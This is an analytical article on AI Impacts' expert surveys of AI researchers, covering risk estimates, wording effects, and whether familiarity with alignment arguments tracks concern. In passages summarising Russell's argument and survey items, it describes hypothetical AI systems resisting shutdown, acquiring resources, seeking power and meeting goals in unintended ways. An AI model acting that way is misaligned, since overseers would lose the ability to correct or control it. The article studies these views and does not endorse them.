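# What the AI Impacts expert surveys show about familiarity with alignment and estimates of AI risk

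## The 2016 survey and how the series works

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks published AI researchers how fast the technology will advance and how well or badly it will turn out for humanity. Its best-known result is that the median researcher gives a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. People also use the surveys to judge whether researchers who know more about AI risk worry about it more. If they do, low estimates elsewhere in the field might partly reflect inattention; otherwise, the worry needs some other explanation. The answer depends a good deal on how the questionnaire measures knowledge of AI risk.

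Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led every round. Her October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, published by AI Impacts, lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results were not yet available when she wrote it. For the first round, she and John Salvatier, also of AI Impacts, worked with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They invited every researcher who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The 2022 round used the same two conferences, and the 2023 round used six publication venues. An "expert" in these surveys is someone who has recently published AI research. The organizers did not check whether the people they invited had studied the future of AI or its risks.

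### What the questionnaire asks

Several of the main questions refer to the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). By the definition in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The definition is demanding, because machines that outdid people at everything but cost more to run would not meet it.

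The 5% figure comes from the overall-impact question, in which respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and estimate how positive or negative its long-run effect on humanity will be. They divide 100% among five outcomes. The best is "extremely good", for which the questionnaire gives rapid growth in human flourishing as an example, and the worst is "extremely bad", for which the example is human extinction. Between them are "on balance good", "on balance bad" and a middle option, "more or less neutral". Researchers who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive still have to suppose that it does. Extinction is only an example of the worst outcome, so some respondents may have had other disasters in mind.

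The questionnaire later includes a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, the problem of making an advanced AI system pursue what people want. Russell argues that a system's utility function, the measure of success it acts to maximize, may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. He adds that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

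He then considers a system that controls *n* variables but whose objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. Extreme values of the other variables don't count against the objective, so the system will often set them to extremes if that helps with the *k* that count. For example, a system that runs a factory for the highest output, with no term in its objective for the river next door, will avoid harming the river only by chance. Russell likens the result to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". After the passage, respondents say how important the problem is. They also say how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is, compared with other problems in AI.

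Questions about the respondents themselves come at the end. One asks how much thought they have given in the past to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". The questionnaire illustrates each of the five possible answers with a remark that such a person might make:

| Answer | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this." |
| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" |
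| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" |
| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views" |
| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" |

A companion question offers the same five answers about past thought on when HLMI will arrive.

To keep the survey to about 12 minutes, the organizers gave each person a random selection of the questions. In 2016, 259 people received the question on the timing of HLMI and 97 received a similar one on the automation of all occupations, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the two later rounds. Because the selection was random, each smaller group should resemble the respondents as a whole. AI Impacts has had to correct readers who took a low count for a question to mean that people refused to answer it.

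### The 2016 results

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported that 352 of the 1,634 authors they contacted responded (21%). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. On the overall-impact question, the median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad".

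The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. Suppose five researchers put 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% on the worst outcome. The median is 5% and the mean is 7.2%. If the most worried researcher now says 90%, the mean rises to 21.2% and the median stays at 5%. A few high answers can raise the mean a lot without changing the median, which is how the 2022 survey could produce a median of 5% and a mean of 14% from the same answers.

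The 2016 median describes the middle of the group and doesn't show how worried its most worried members were. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports that 3% of the 2016 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more. Grace also warns against reading "median 5%" as if one researcher in twenty expected a catastrophe. The five medians don't describe any one person's view either, and they add up to 80% rather than 100% because the middle person differs from one outcome to the next.

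In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace wrote that scientists' guess of a 5% chance of something near extinction from their own project deserved special note, but could easily turn out to be a "misuse of small probabilities".

About 70% of those who answered called the problem in Russell's argument at least moderately important, though only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. 63% thought it was less valuable, or much less valuable, to work on at that time than other problems in AI. Many researchers evidently accepted that the problem was real but did not consider it urgent.

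Four out of five authors did not answer, so the result depends on whether those who did were typical. To keep opinion from influencing who took part, the organizers did not mention the survey's content or goals in the invitation, and they paid $250 to every tenth person who completed the survey. Afterwards they looked up public information on 406 respondents (the paper does not explain why this exceeds 352) and on a random sample of 399 authors who had not responded. The two groups had studied as undergraduates in similar regions, but respondents had fewer citations on average (2,741 against 4,528) and had started their doctorates more recently (8.6 years earlier against 11.1). Women made up 5.4% of respondents and 10% of nonrespondents.

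Grace and colleagues call these differences small and conclude that the characteristics they measured cannot have caused a large bias. "Small" understates the citation gap, which is about 40%, and the differences in citations, seniority and gender were all statistically significant. Whether they matter depends on how much senior and junior researchers differ in their answers. Neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's forecast of when HLMI would arrive, but the paper gives no such result for risk. Grace and colleagues also could not compare interest in AI risk, because public profiles do not record it, and they accept that unmeasured differences of this kind could have biased the results.

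The 2016 paper breaks down only the timing answers by region, citations and seniority. Neither the paper nor AI Impacts' longer web page on the survey splits the risk answers by prior thought or seniority. The questionnaire included questions on prior thought, but the published tables give only the answers about timing, where 39% of respondents said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. The 2016 results therefore do not show whether researchers who had thought more about AI risk worried more. The first published comparison of that kind in the series uses the 2023 answers.

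### Prior thought and knowledge of alignment

Even where such a comparison exists, prior thought is a rough measure of knowledge. Respondents rate their own, and two people who have read the same three articles may describe themselves differently. They also answer this question at the end, after a series of questions about superhuman machines, which might affect how much past thinking they recall.

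The question also covers a broad subject, since the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines include unemployment, inequality and the concentration of political power. A researcher who has spent years studying automation and wages with an economist could truthfully answer "a great deal" without having encountered Russell's argument. A researcher who studied the argument closely and rejected it could give the same answer, as could one who works on alignment full time. The example given for "a lot" requires only that respondents have views of their own, whatever their basis.

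The 2016 questionnaire has no question on familiarity with the alignment argument. The Russell question comes closest, but it presents the argument and asks respondents to judge it, and nothing in the data shows whether they already knew it. Another question asks how far people's concerns about AI risk stem from misunderstandings of AI research, but this is about other people's knowledge rather than the respondents' own.

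The later rounds did not fill this gap, as far as their published description shows. Most of their questions repeat those of 2016. In the paper on those rounds, Grace and colleagues describe new questions about extinction, the traits of future AI systems, particular harmful scenarios and the preferred speed of progress, but none that test what respondents know about alignment research or ask whether they have read any.

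### The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues

Between the first and second AI Impacts surveys, another team surveyed almost the same population and got a lower estimate. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. They received 524 responses (20%), most in the autumn of 2019. They also wrote again to the 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 replied. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had also worked on the 2016 survey.

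Across both groups, 373 people answered the question on overall impact. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016, and the median for "extremely good" was 20%, the same as in 2016.

One possible reason is that the definition changed. The newly contacted authors answered about *human-level* machine intelligence, which exists when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This standard is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out some tasks and does not require machines to be cheaper. Respondents might well think a milder event is less likely to end in extinction, but they should then also think it is less likely to end extremely well, and the median for that outcome did not change.

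Zhang and colleagues could partly check this because the people they recontacted from 2016 still received the old definition. They turned each person's answers into a single score, with "more or less neutral" as 0 and "on balance good" as 1, and found no significant difference between the two definitions. Overall optimism had also hardly changed since 2016. The average score was 0.59, compared with 0.52 three years earlier, and the difference was not statistically significant. These tests cover the whole range of outcomes, so they could miss a shift confined to the worst one, and the recontacted group was small.

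AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that the 2019 team changed so many questions that much of its data is not directly comparable with the ESPAI rounds. The 2016 results suggest that such changes can matter. Respondents put the date with a 50% chance of full automation 45 years away when forecasting all tasks and 122 years away when forecasting all occupations, though the two events are nearly the same.

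Respondents' views may also have differed less than the medians of 2% and 5% suggest. People tend to give round numbers for probabilities, so a median can jump from one common answer to the next when a modest share of respondents change their views slightly. When AI Impacts asked a new sample the question with its 2016 wording in 2022, the median was again 5%. This is consistent with wording having lowered the 2019 figure, but it does not rule out a difference in who answered or a real dip in concern that had reversed by 2022.

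## Risk estimates in 2022 and 2023 and the effect of wording

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 responded. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and 2,778 people responded. Between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and many people signed two open letters warning of the dangers of AI.

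Broader recruitment in 2023 makes the survey rounds harder to compare. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, held very similar opinions to the full sample. However, the detailed comparison they published covers forecast dates but not estimates of risk.

### The overall-impact question

The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both rounds, as it had been in 2016. The means moved more. The figures for all five outcomes come from AI Impacts for the first two rounds and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) for the third:

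| Mean probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The mean estimate for the worst outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The drop may reflect an unusual result in 2022 rather than declining concern, since the mean was also 9% in 2016. The 2022 sample was also smaller, with 559 answers to this question compared with 2,704 in 2023.

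Respondents disagreed widely. In 2022, a quarter put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0% and almost half put it at 10% or more. The median falls between those values, in a range that only about a quarter of respondents chose. In 2023, one in ten put the chance at 25% or more.

A respondent can give an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance and still be optimistic overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

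### The extinction questions

Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explains that the meaning of "extremely bad" had come to seem ambiguous, so she added two questions that named extinction explicitly. A third followed in 2023. Each asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and only the cause or the period differs. Grace and colleagues give these results:

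| Cause and period | 2022: n | Median | Mean | 2023: n | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question asks about human extinction caused by losing control of an AI system, which is one of the ways an AI advance could cause human extinction, the subject of the first question. The second outcome therefore cannot be more probable than the first, yet its median and mean estimates were higher in both years.

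No individual respondent need have made this mistake, because the organizers assigned the versions at random and nobody saw more than one. The groups could also have differed by chance. Grace pointed out in 2022 that the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%, so a few more people on one side could have doubled it. AI Impacts offered a second explanation, the representativeness heuristic, which is the tendency to judge a story likely because it fits one's idea of how such things happen. The question about an AI system escaping human control describes a familiar story, which the question about "future AI advances" does not.

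Chance could plausibly explain the difference in 2022, when each group had about 150 people, but it is a poor explanation for the 2023 gap between 16.2% and 19.4%. Given how widely the answers varied, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time in groups as large as those in 2023. The wording probably had an effect, either through the heuristic or because some respondents took the loss of control as given and estimated only what would follow from it.

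The answers to the third question are at least logically consistent, since they don't rate a catastrophe within 100 years as more likely than one at any time. They also suggest that respondents place most of the risk within the next century.

All three questions drew a very wide range of answers. The 1,321 human answers to the first question ran from 0% to 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10% to the same question, with nine-tenths of their estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%.

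### Why the direct questions drew higher means

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey answered both the overall-impact question and one of the extinction questions. The mean estimate was 9% for the worst outcome on the overall-impact question and between 14.4% and 19.4% on the extinction questions. If anything, the overall-impact estimate should be higher, because that question assumes that HLMI exists and its worst outcome could include disasters short of extinction or disempowerment.

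One possible explanation is the question format. The overall-impact question has respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, so any probability they give to the worst one must come from the other four, three of which are neutral or better. Someone with no idea what will happen might put 20% on each. Asked for the probability of a single event, the same person might think of it as either happening or not and write 50%. Few respondents are that uncertain, but even slight tendencies toward 20% on one question and 50% on the other would be enough to separate the means.

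The format can't easily explain the whole gap, because the format was the same in 2022, when the means were 14% for the overall-impact question and 15.7% for the first extinction question. The 2022 group was small, so the gap that year may have been larger than it looked. On the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both years, the medians did not change and the means moved by about one point, in opposite directions, so the drop in the overall-impact mean after 2022 was not part of a general drop in concern.

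### Extinction and disempowerment

None of the survey's questions supports shortening the result to a 5% chance of human extinction, as news reports often do. A respondent who expects people to live on in comfort, with AI systems permanently making every important decision, could count this as permanent and severe disempowerment. That respondent might answer 10% but put only a 1% chance on everyone dying.

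In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace writes that she deliberately made the wording broad to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. She accepts that the answers do not show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and she suspects the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. The difference between "extinction" and "disempowerment" matters for prevention because the two words may bring different causes to mind.

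### Larger effects in the answers about timing

Changes in wording shift the risk estimates by a few percentage points but the timing estimates by decades. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The gap was wider in 2022, when the corresponding dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation.

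As in 2016, the forecasts lie decades apart although the two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. They list several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Respondents forecast the automation of particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they forecast the automation of all of them.
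- Some may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have forecast when employers would actually replace people, although the instructions told them to consider only whether it would be feasible.

Wording also affected forecasts when the event and its definition stayed the same. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. In the 2022 survey, the figures were 29 and 46 years. Neither format is obviously better, so Grace and colleagues use both and give them equal weight.

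By comparison, the median risk estimates look steady, at 5% or 10% on every version of the question. AI Impacts varied the event, the cause and the period, but always asked for a percentage. Changing the kind of number requested had doubled the estimated time to HLMI.

### Percentages and odds

Another team varied the wording with members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced the results of a tournament held from June to October 2022 among specialists in threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Ezra Karger and colleagues wrote the full report in 2023. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

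Karger and colleagues also surveyed college graduates, whose median for the same event was 2%. In a follow-up, they showed people from this sample examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of about 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. The typical respondent now thought extinction from AI less likely than another of the examples, the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States.

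The experiment changed both the examples and the format at once, so it can't show which change mattered. It also doesn't show which answer is closer to people's real beliefs, because an empty box with a percent sign suggests numbers between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents suggests very small ones.

Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that this is unlikely to be a big problem for her survey. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a tiny number. She adds that she knows of only one experiment that found the effect, and that even if the effect is real, the lower answers may not be more reliable.

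The argument about whole numbers counters one version of the objection, that researchers have a tiny estimate and round it badly. A quarter of respondents answered 0% in 2022, so people were willing to use the bottom of the scale. The argument is weaker if people have no settled estimate and form one to suit the question. The college graduates could also have entered 0% or 1%, but their median was 2%.

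Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, though they expect expertise and quantitative training to reduce it. Giving a random half of a future sample the "1 in X" version would test this. None of the rounds from 2016 to 2023 included this comparison.

### The alignment problem and safety research

Respondents took Russell's argument more seriously than they had in 2016. In 2023, 54% called the problem very important (41%) or among the most important in the field (13%), and only 14% said it was unimportant or not a real problem. Answers were more divided in 2022, when 21% put it in the top category and 18% dismissed it.

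Most respondents still did not think the alignment problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. In 2023, 31% thought it was, 39% thought it was about as valuable, and 30% thought it was less valuable. But the share who thought it was less valuable had fallen considerably, from 63% in 2016 and 40% in 2022.

A researcher can consistently call a problem very important without ranking it above others, since other problems in AI may be very important too. Difficulty may also put people off, as 57% thought this problem harder than most, and some may prefer to wait until the systems in question exist. The format probably makes the argument slightly more persuasive, because respondents read a case for the problem by a well-known computer scientist and no case against it.

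Respondents' other answers suggest that they accept some parts of Russell's argument more readily than others. In 2023, 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which is close to his point about getting what you ask for. Of the 11 traits listed, only "take actions to attain power", which is close to his point about acquiring resources, had a median below an even chance. In addition, 55% said that people's concerns about AI risk were almost entirely or to a large extent due to misunderstandings of AI research.

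Support for safety research grew mainly between the first two rounds. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more or much more priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Respondents judged this relative to the priority the research had at the time, so if the field grew in those years, the same answer in a later round implies a higher absolute level of priority.

The question defines "safety research" broadly, with examples that include research on making machine learning easier to interpret, on how policy can spread the benefits of AI, and on long-term existential risks. Someone who worries only about false information, which 86% of respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern, could ask for more safety research without accepting any of Russell's argument. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example, about bias in AI models, and their answers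 matched those of the other half.

### The forecasts for mathematics

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked for forecasts of three milestones in mathematics, whose exact conditions matter when comparing the forecasts with later results. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to. The combined forecast gave AI at least even odds of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, where the problems have known solutions, within ten years. Grace and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, less than a year after the survey. That contest is for school students, so the result does not meet the Putnam condition. AI had even odds of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans" only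 after 27 years, in 2050. It had even odds after 22 years of being able to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems worthy of top journals, a milestone that also requires the system to come up with the theorems.

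## The 2023 answers by prior thought and by seniority

The overall estimates for 2023 combine answers from researchers who could not remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines with answers from researchers who were particularly interested in the subject. In an appendix, Grace and colleagues compare two groups by how much prior thought they reported. The high-thought group is the 1,113 respondents who answered "a lot" or "a great deal", and the low-thought group is the 621 who answered "a little" or "very little". People who answered "a moderate amount" are in neither group. About one respondent in ten chose "a great deal", so roughly three-quarters of the high-thought group chose "a lot".

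| | High-thought group | Low-thought group |
|---|---|---|
| Median on the extinction questions | 9% | 5% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 15% | 10% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" more than 10% | 71% | 34% |
| Share giving "extremely good" more than 10% | 41% | 68% |

The medians show a small difference or none, but the last two rows suggest that people who have thought about the subject take a much darker view of it. The two sets of figures cannot both be right. Grace and colleagues conclude that these people do take a darker view, and call the differences substantial.

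### A probable error in the published shares

If 71% of a group gave the worst outcome a probability above 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, but the published median is 5%. The figures for "extremely good" also conflict. If only 41% of the high-thought group gave that outcome a probability above 10%, the median can be no higher than 10%, but the published median is 15%.

Grace and colleagues do not define the groups behind these medians, so the "thought more" group might include people with a moderate amount of prior thought, which could lower its median. But that would not explain the shares of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. Of the 2,704 people who answered the overall-impact question, 38% did so, or about 1,028 people. The high-thought group would account for 790 of them (71% of 1,113) and the low-thought group for 211 (34% of 621). That would leave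 only about 27 among the other 970 respondents, most of whom had presumably given the subject a moderate amount of thought. The share would then be 34% among people who had thought little, about 3% among people in the middle and 71% among people who had thought a lot, which is hard to explain.

The extinction questions also make the 71% look doubtful. The high-thought group's median of 9% means that at most half of the group gave 10% or more. Respondents generally gave higher numbers on the extinction questions than on the overall-impact question, so it would be odd if far more of this group had gone above 10% on overall impact.

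A simple slip would explain all this, if the 71% and the 41% were swapped in the table and "more than 10%" should read "at least 10%". Then 41% of the high-thought group and 34% of the low-thought group gave "extremely bad" at least 10%, which fits medians of 5%. For "extremely good" the shares become 71% and 68%, which fits medians of 15% and 10%. The total also fits. The two groups supply about 667 of the 1,028 people, leaving 361 among the other 970, or 37%. That is between 34% and 41%, as one would expect for people with a moderate amount of prior thought.

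"More than" must be changed to "at least" because 68% of the low-thought group cannot have answered above 10% if their median was exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues also mix the two phrases elsewhere, describing the same shares on the extinction questions as "greater than 10%" in the text and "10% or higher" in a figure. Exchanging the two whole rows would not help, because 68% of the low-thought group would then have given the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, which is impossible with a median of 5%.

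All of this is an inference from the published figures. Grace and colleagues printed the same shares in their January 2024 preprint, so the conflict predates the journal version of October 2025. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace cites this comparison and writes that people who had thought more gave "similar and somewhat higher numbers", which is a fair description of 41% against 34% but an odd one of 71% against 34%. The anonymized answers are public, so counting them would settle the matter. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and published the code in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, but studied when AI will reach its milestones.

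### What remains of the link

If the exchange is right, the high-thought group was seven percentage points more likely to give the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%. In groups of this size, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The three-point gap for "extremely good" could easily be due to chance. People who had thought more would then be slightly more worried and no less hopeful, whereas according to the published shares, they were far less hopeful.

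The difference on the extinction questions was probably also smaller than the medians of 9% and 5% suggest, because answers cluster at round numbers. At most half of the high-thought group gave 10% or more, compared with about 47% of all respondents.

Grace and colleagues use the link when they discuss the experiment in which college graduates gave far lower estimates after seeing examples of rare events. They argue that people who have thought more about AI risk have more experience of reasoning about improbable events. If such experience led to tiny estimates, this group should have given lower numbers than others, but it gave higher ones. The argument still holds when the two figures are exchanged, since it only requires that the high-thought group's estimates not be lower.

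### Whether thinking leads to worry

Even a well-established link would not show that thinking about AI risk makes people worry. Grace and colleagues write that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions about it, but that people may also think about it because they are concerned. For example, two researchers might hear Russell's argument. One finds it alarming and spends the next year reading about it, while the other finds it silly and forgets it. Neither later changes their mind, but a survey would show that the one who had thought more was more worried.

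Interest in AI could produce a similar pattern without worry. The high-thought group had the higher median for "extremely good", and perhaps people who expect AI to change everything, for better or worse, are more inclined to think about it. A survey that questions one group once cannot separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear the arguments, or at least question the same people before and after they hear them. Two later studies did some of this, with small samples.

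### Familiarity with named safety concepts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer than the ESPAI to measuring knowledge of alignment. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at NeurIPS, and 111 responded (10%). They rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Many had at most heard of them:

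| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | The problem Russell describes | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

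These are still self-ratings, since Field did not test whether people could explain the concepts. But people can more easily say whether they know a particular term than whether they have given a broad subject "a lot" of thought.

People who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Those who knew instrumental convergence better were less inclined to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", but the correlation was weak (−0.23), corresponding to about 5% of the variation in the answers. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The first group had only about 25 people, so the 15% represents about four of them. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity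 with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

The result may instead largely reflect the safety researchers in the sample. They made up about 9% of respondents, and Field recruited most of them from the AI safety fellowship that supported the study. They know the concepts because they work on them, and they firmly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement with it was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. About ten people with such distinct views could produce much of a weak correlation, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's views. Recomputing the correlation for academics alone would test this.

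Some respondents accepted the ideas without knowing the terms for them. Although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI systems. Most (77%) also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also ran a randomized experiment, which could in principle show causation. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One passage came from the essay by Russell that the ESPAI also draws on. The baseline passage was a *Wired* article on blocking malicious uses of AI that did not mention human extinction. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could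 have detected only a large effect. Reading one excerpt for a few minutes is also a poor substitute for the years of reading that someone with "a great deal" of prior thought may have done.

### An audience before and after a talk

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the same people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys.

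The main question was the first of the ESPAI extinction questions, with two changes. It told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and it offered seven ranges instead of a blank space. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard or read about the arguments:

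| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study compares each person's second answer with their own first one, so existing worry cannot explain the rise in the way it could explain the link in the ESPAI. Of the two studies, this one gives better evidence that hearing the arguments can raise estimates. However, no comparison group heard a different talk. People answered minutes after listening to a persuasive speaker, who is also a co-author of the study, and some may have felt that they were supposed to be more worried. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and note that anonymous polling reduces it. It is unknown whether the change lasted a week.

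The answers before the talk are harder to reconcile with the idea that familiarity increases worry. If hearing the arguments permanently raises estimates, people who had already heard them should have started with higher estimates than newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and the answers before the talk. They did find one afterward, when the more familiar people gave lower estimates.

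One possible explanation is that the effect of hearing the arguments fades. Another is that newcomers who attend a talk with such a title are already unusually worried, which would hide a link that exists among people in general. The audience was not typical of AI researchers, whose median answer to the original question was 5%. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers, in any subject.

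### Seniority

Seniority is closer than prior thought to a measure of experience with AI research itself. Grace and colleagues report the share of each group that gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%:

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started doctorate by 2018 | 58.8% |
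| Started doctorate by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started doctorate by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concludes that seniority had "little effect". This seems fair when seniority is measured by citations or by when respondents started their doctorate, since those figures stay within about five points of the overall share and follow no consistent direction. It is less convincing for time in the field, where the share falls at every step and ends almost ten points below the overall share.

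The groups also overlap, which makes the differences look smaller. Everyone counts in the first row, and a researcher with 25 years in the field also counts in each of the last three. The median respondent had spent five years in their area. If about half of the respondents therefore belong in the row for five or more years, the share among the less experienced half must be about 61%, 13 points higher than among the more experienced half.

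Grace and colleagues do not give the sizes of these groups, but their data on when respondents expect HLMI to arrive suggest a rough size. About 1,700 people gave such a forecast, and the paper breaks the forecasts down by citations for only 229 of them and by time in the field for 208. The figure of 229 is almost exactly what one would expect if Grace and colleagues had citation counts only for the 369 randomly chosen respondents whose public records they looked up. The table on risk is probably also based on a few hundred people, with a few dozen in each of the most senior groups.

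With 50 people in the group, the margin of error on the 48.0% would be about 14 points in either direction. The group would need around 100 members to make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap. The figures for time in the field are therefore too uncertain to establish either that veterans worry less or that seniority makes little difference. They do not support the idea that long experience in AI research makes people more worried.

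The 5% threshold also limits the comparison, because a slight change of view can move someone across it, while answers of 5% and 50% are counted the same. Medians and means for each group would be more informative, but the paper has none by seniority.

### Employer and region

Respondents in industry and academia had the same median, 5%, for both "extremely bad" and the extinction questions. Those in industry were a little more hopeful, with medians of 12.75% for "extremely good" and 30% for "on balance good", compared with 10% and 25% in academia.

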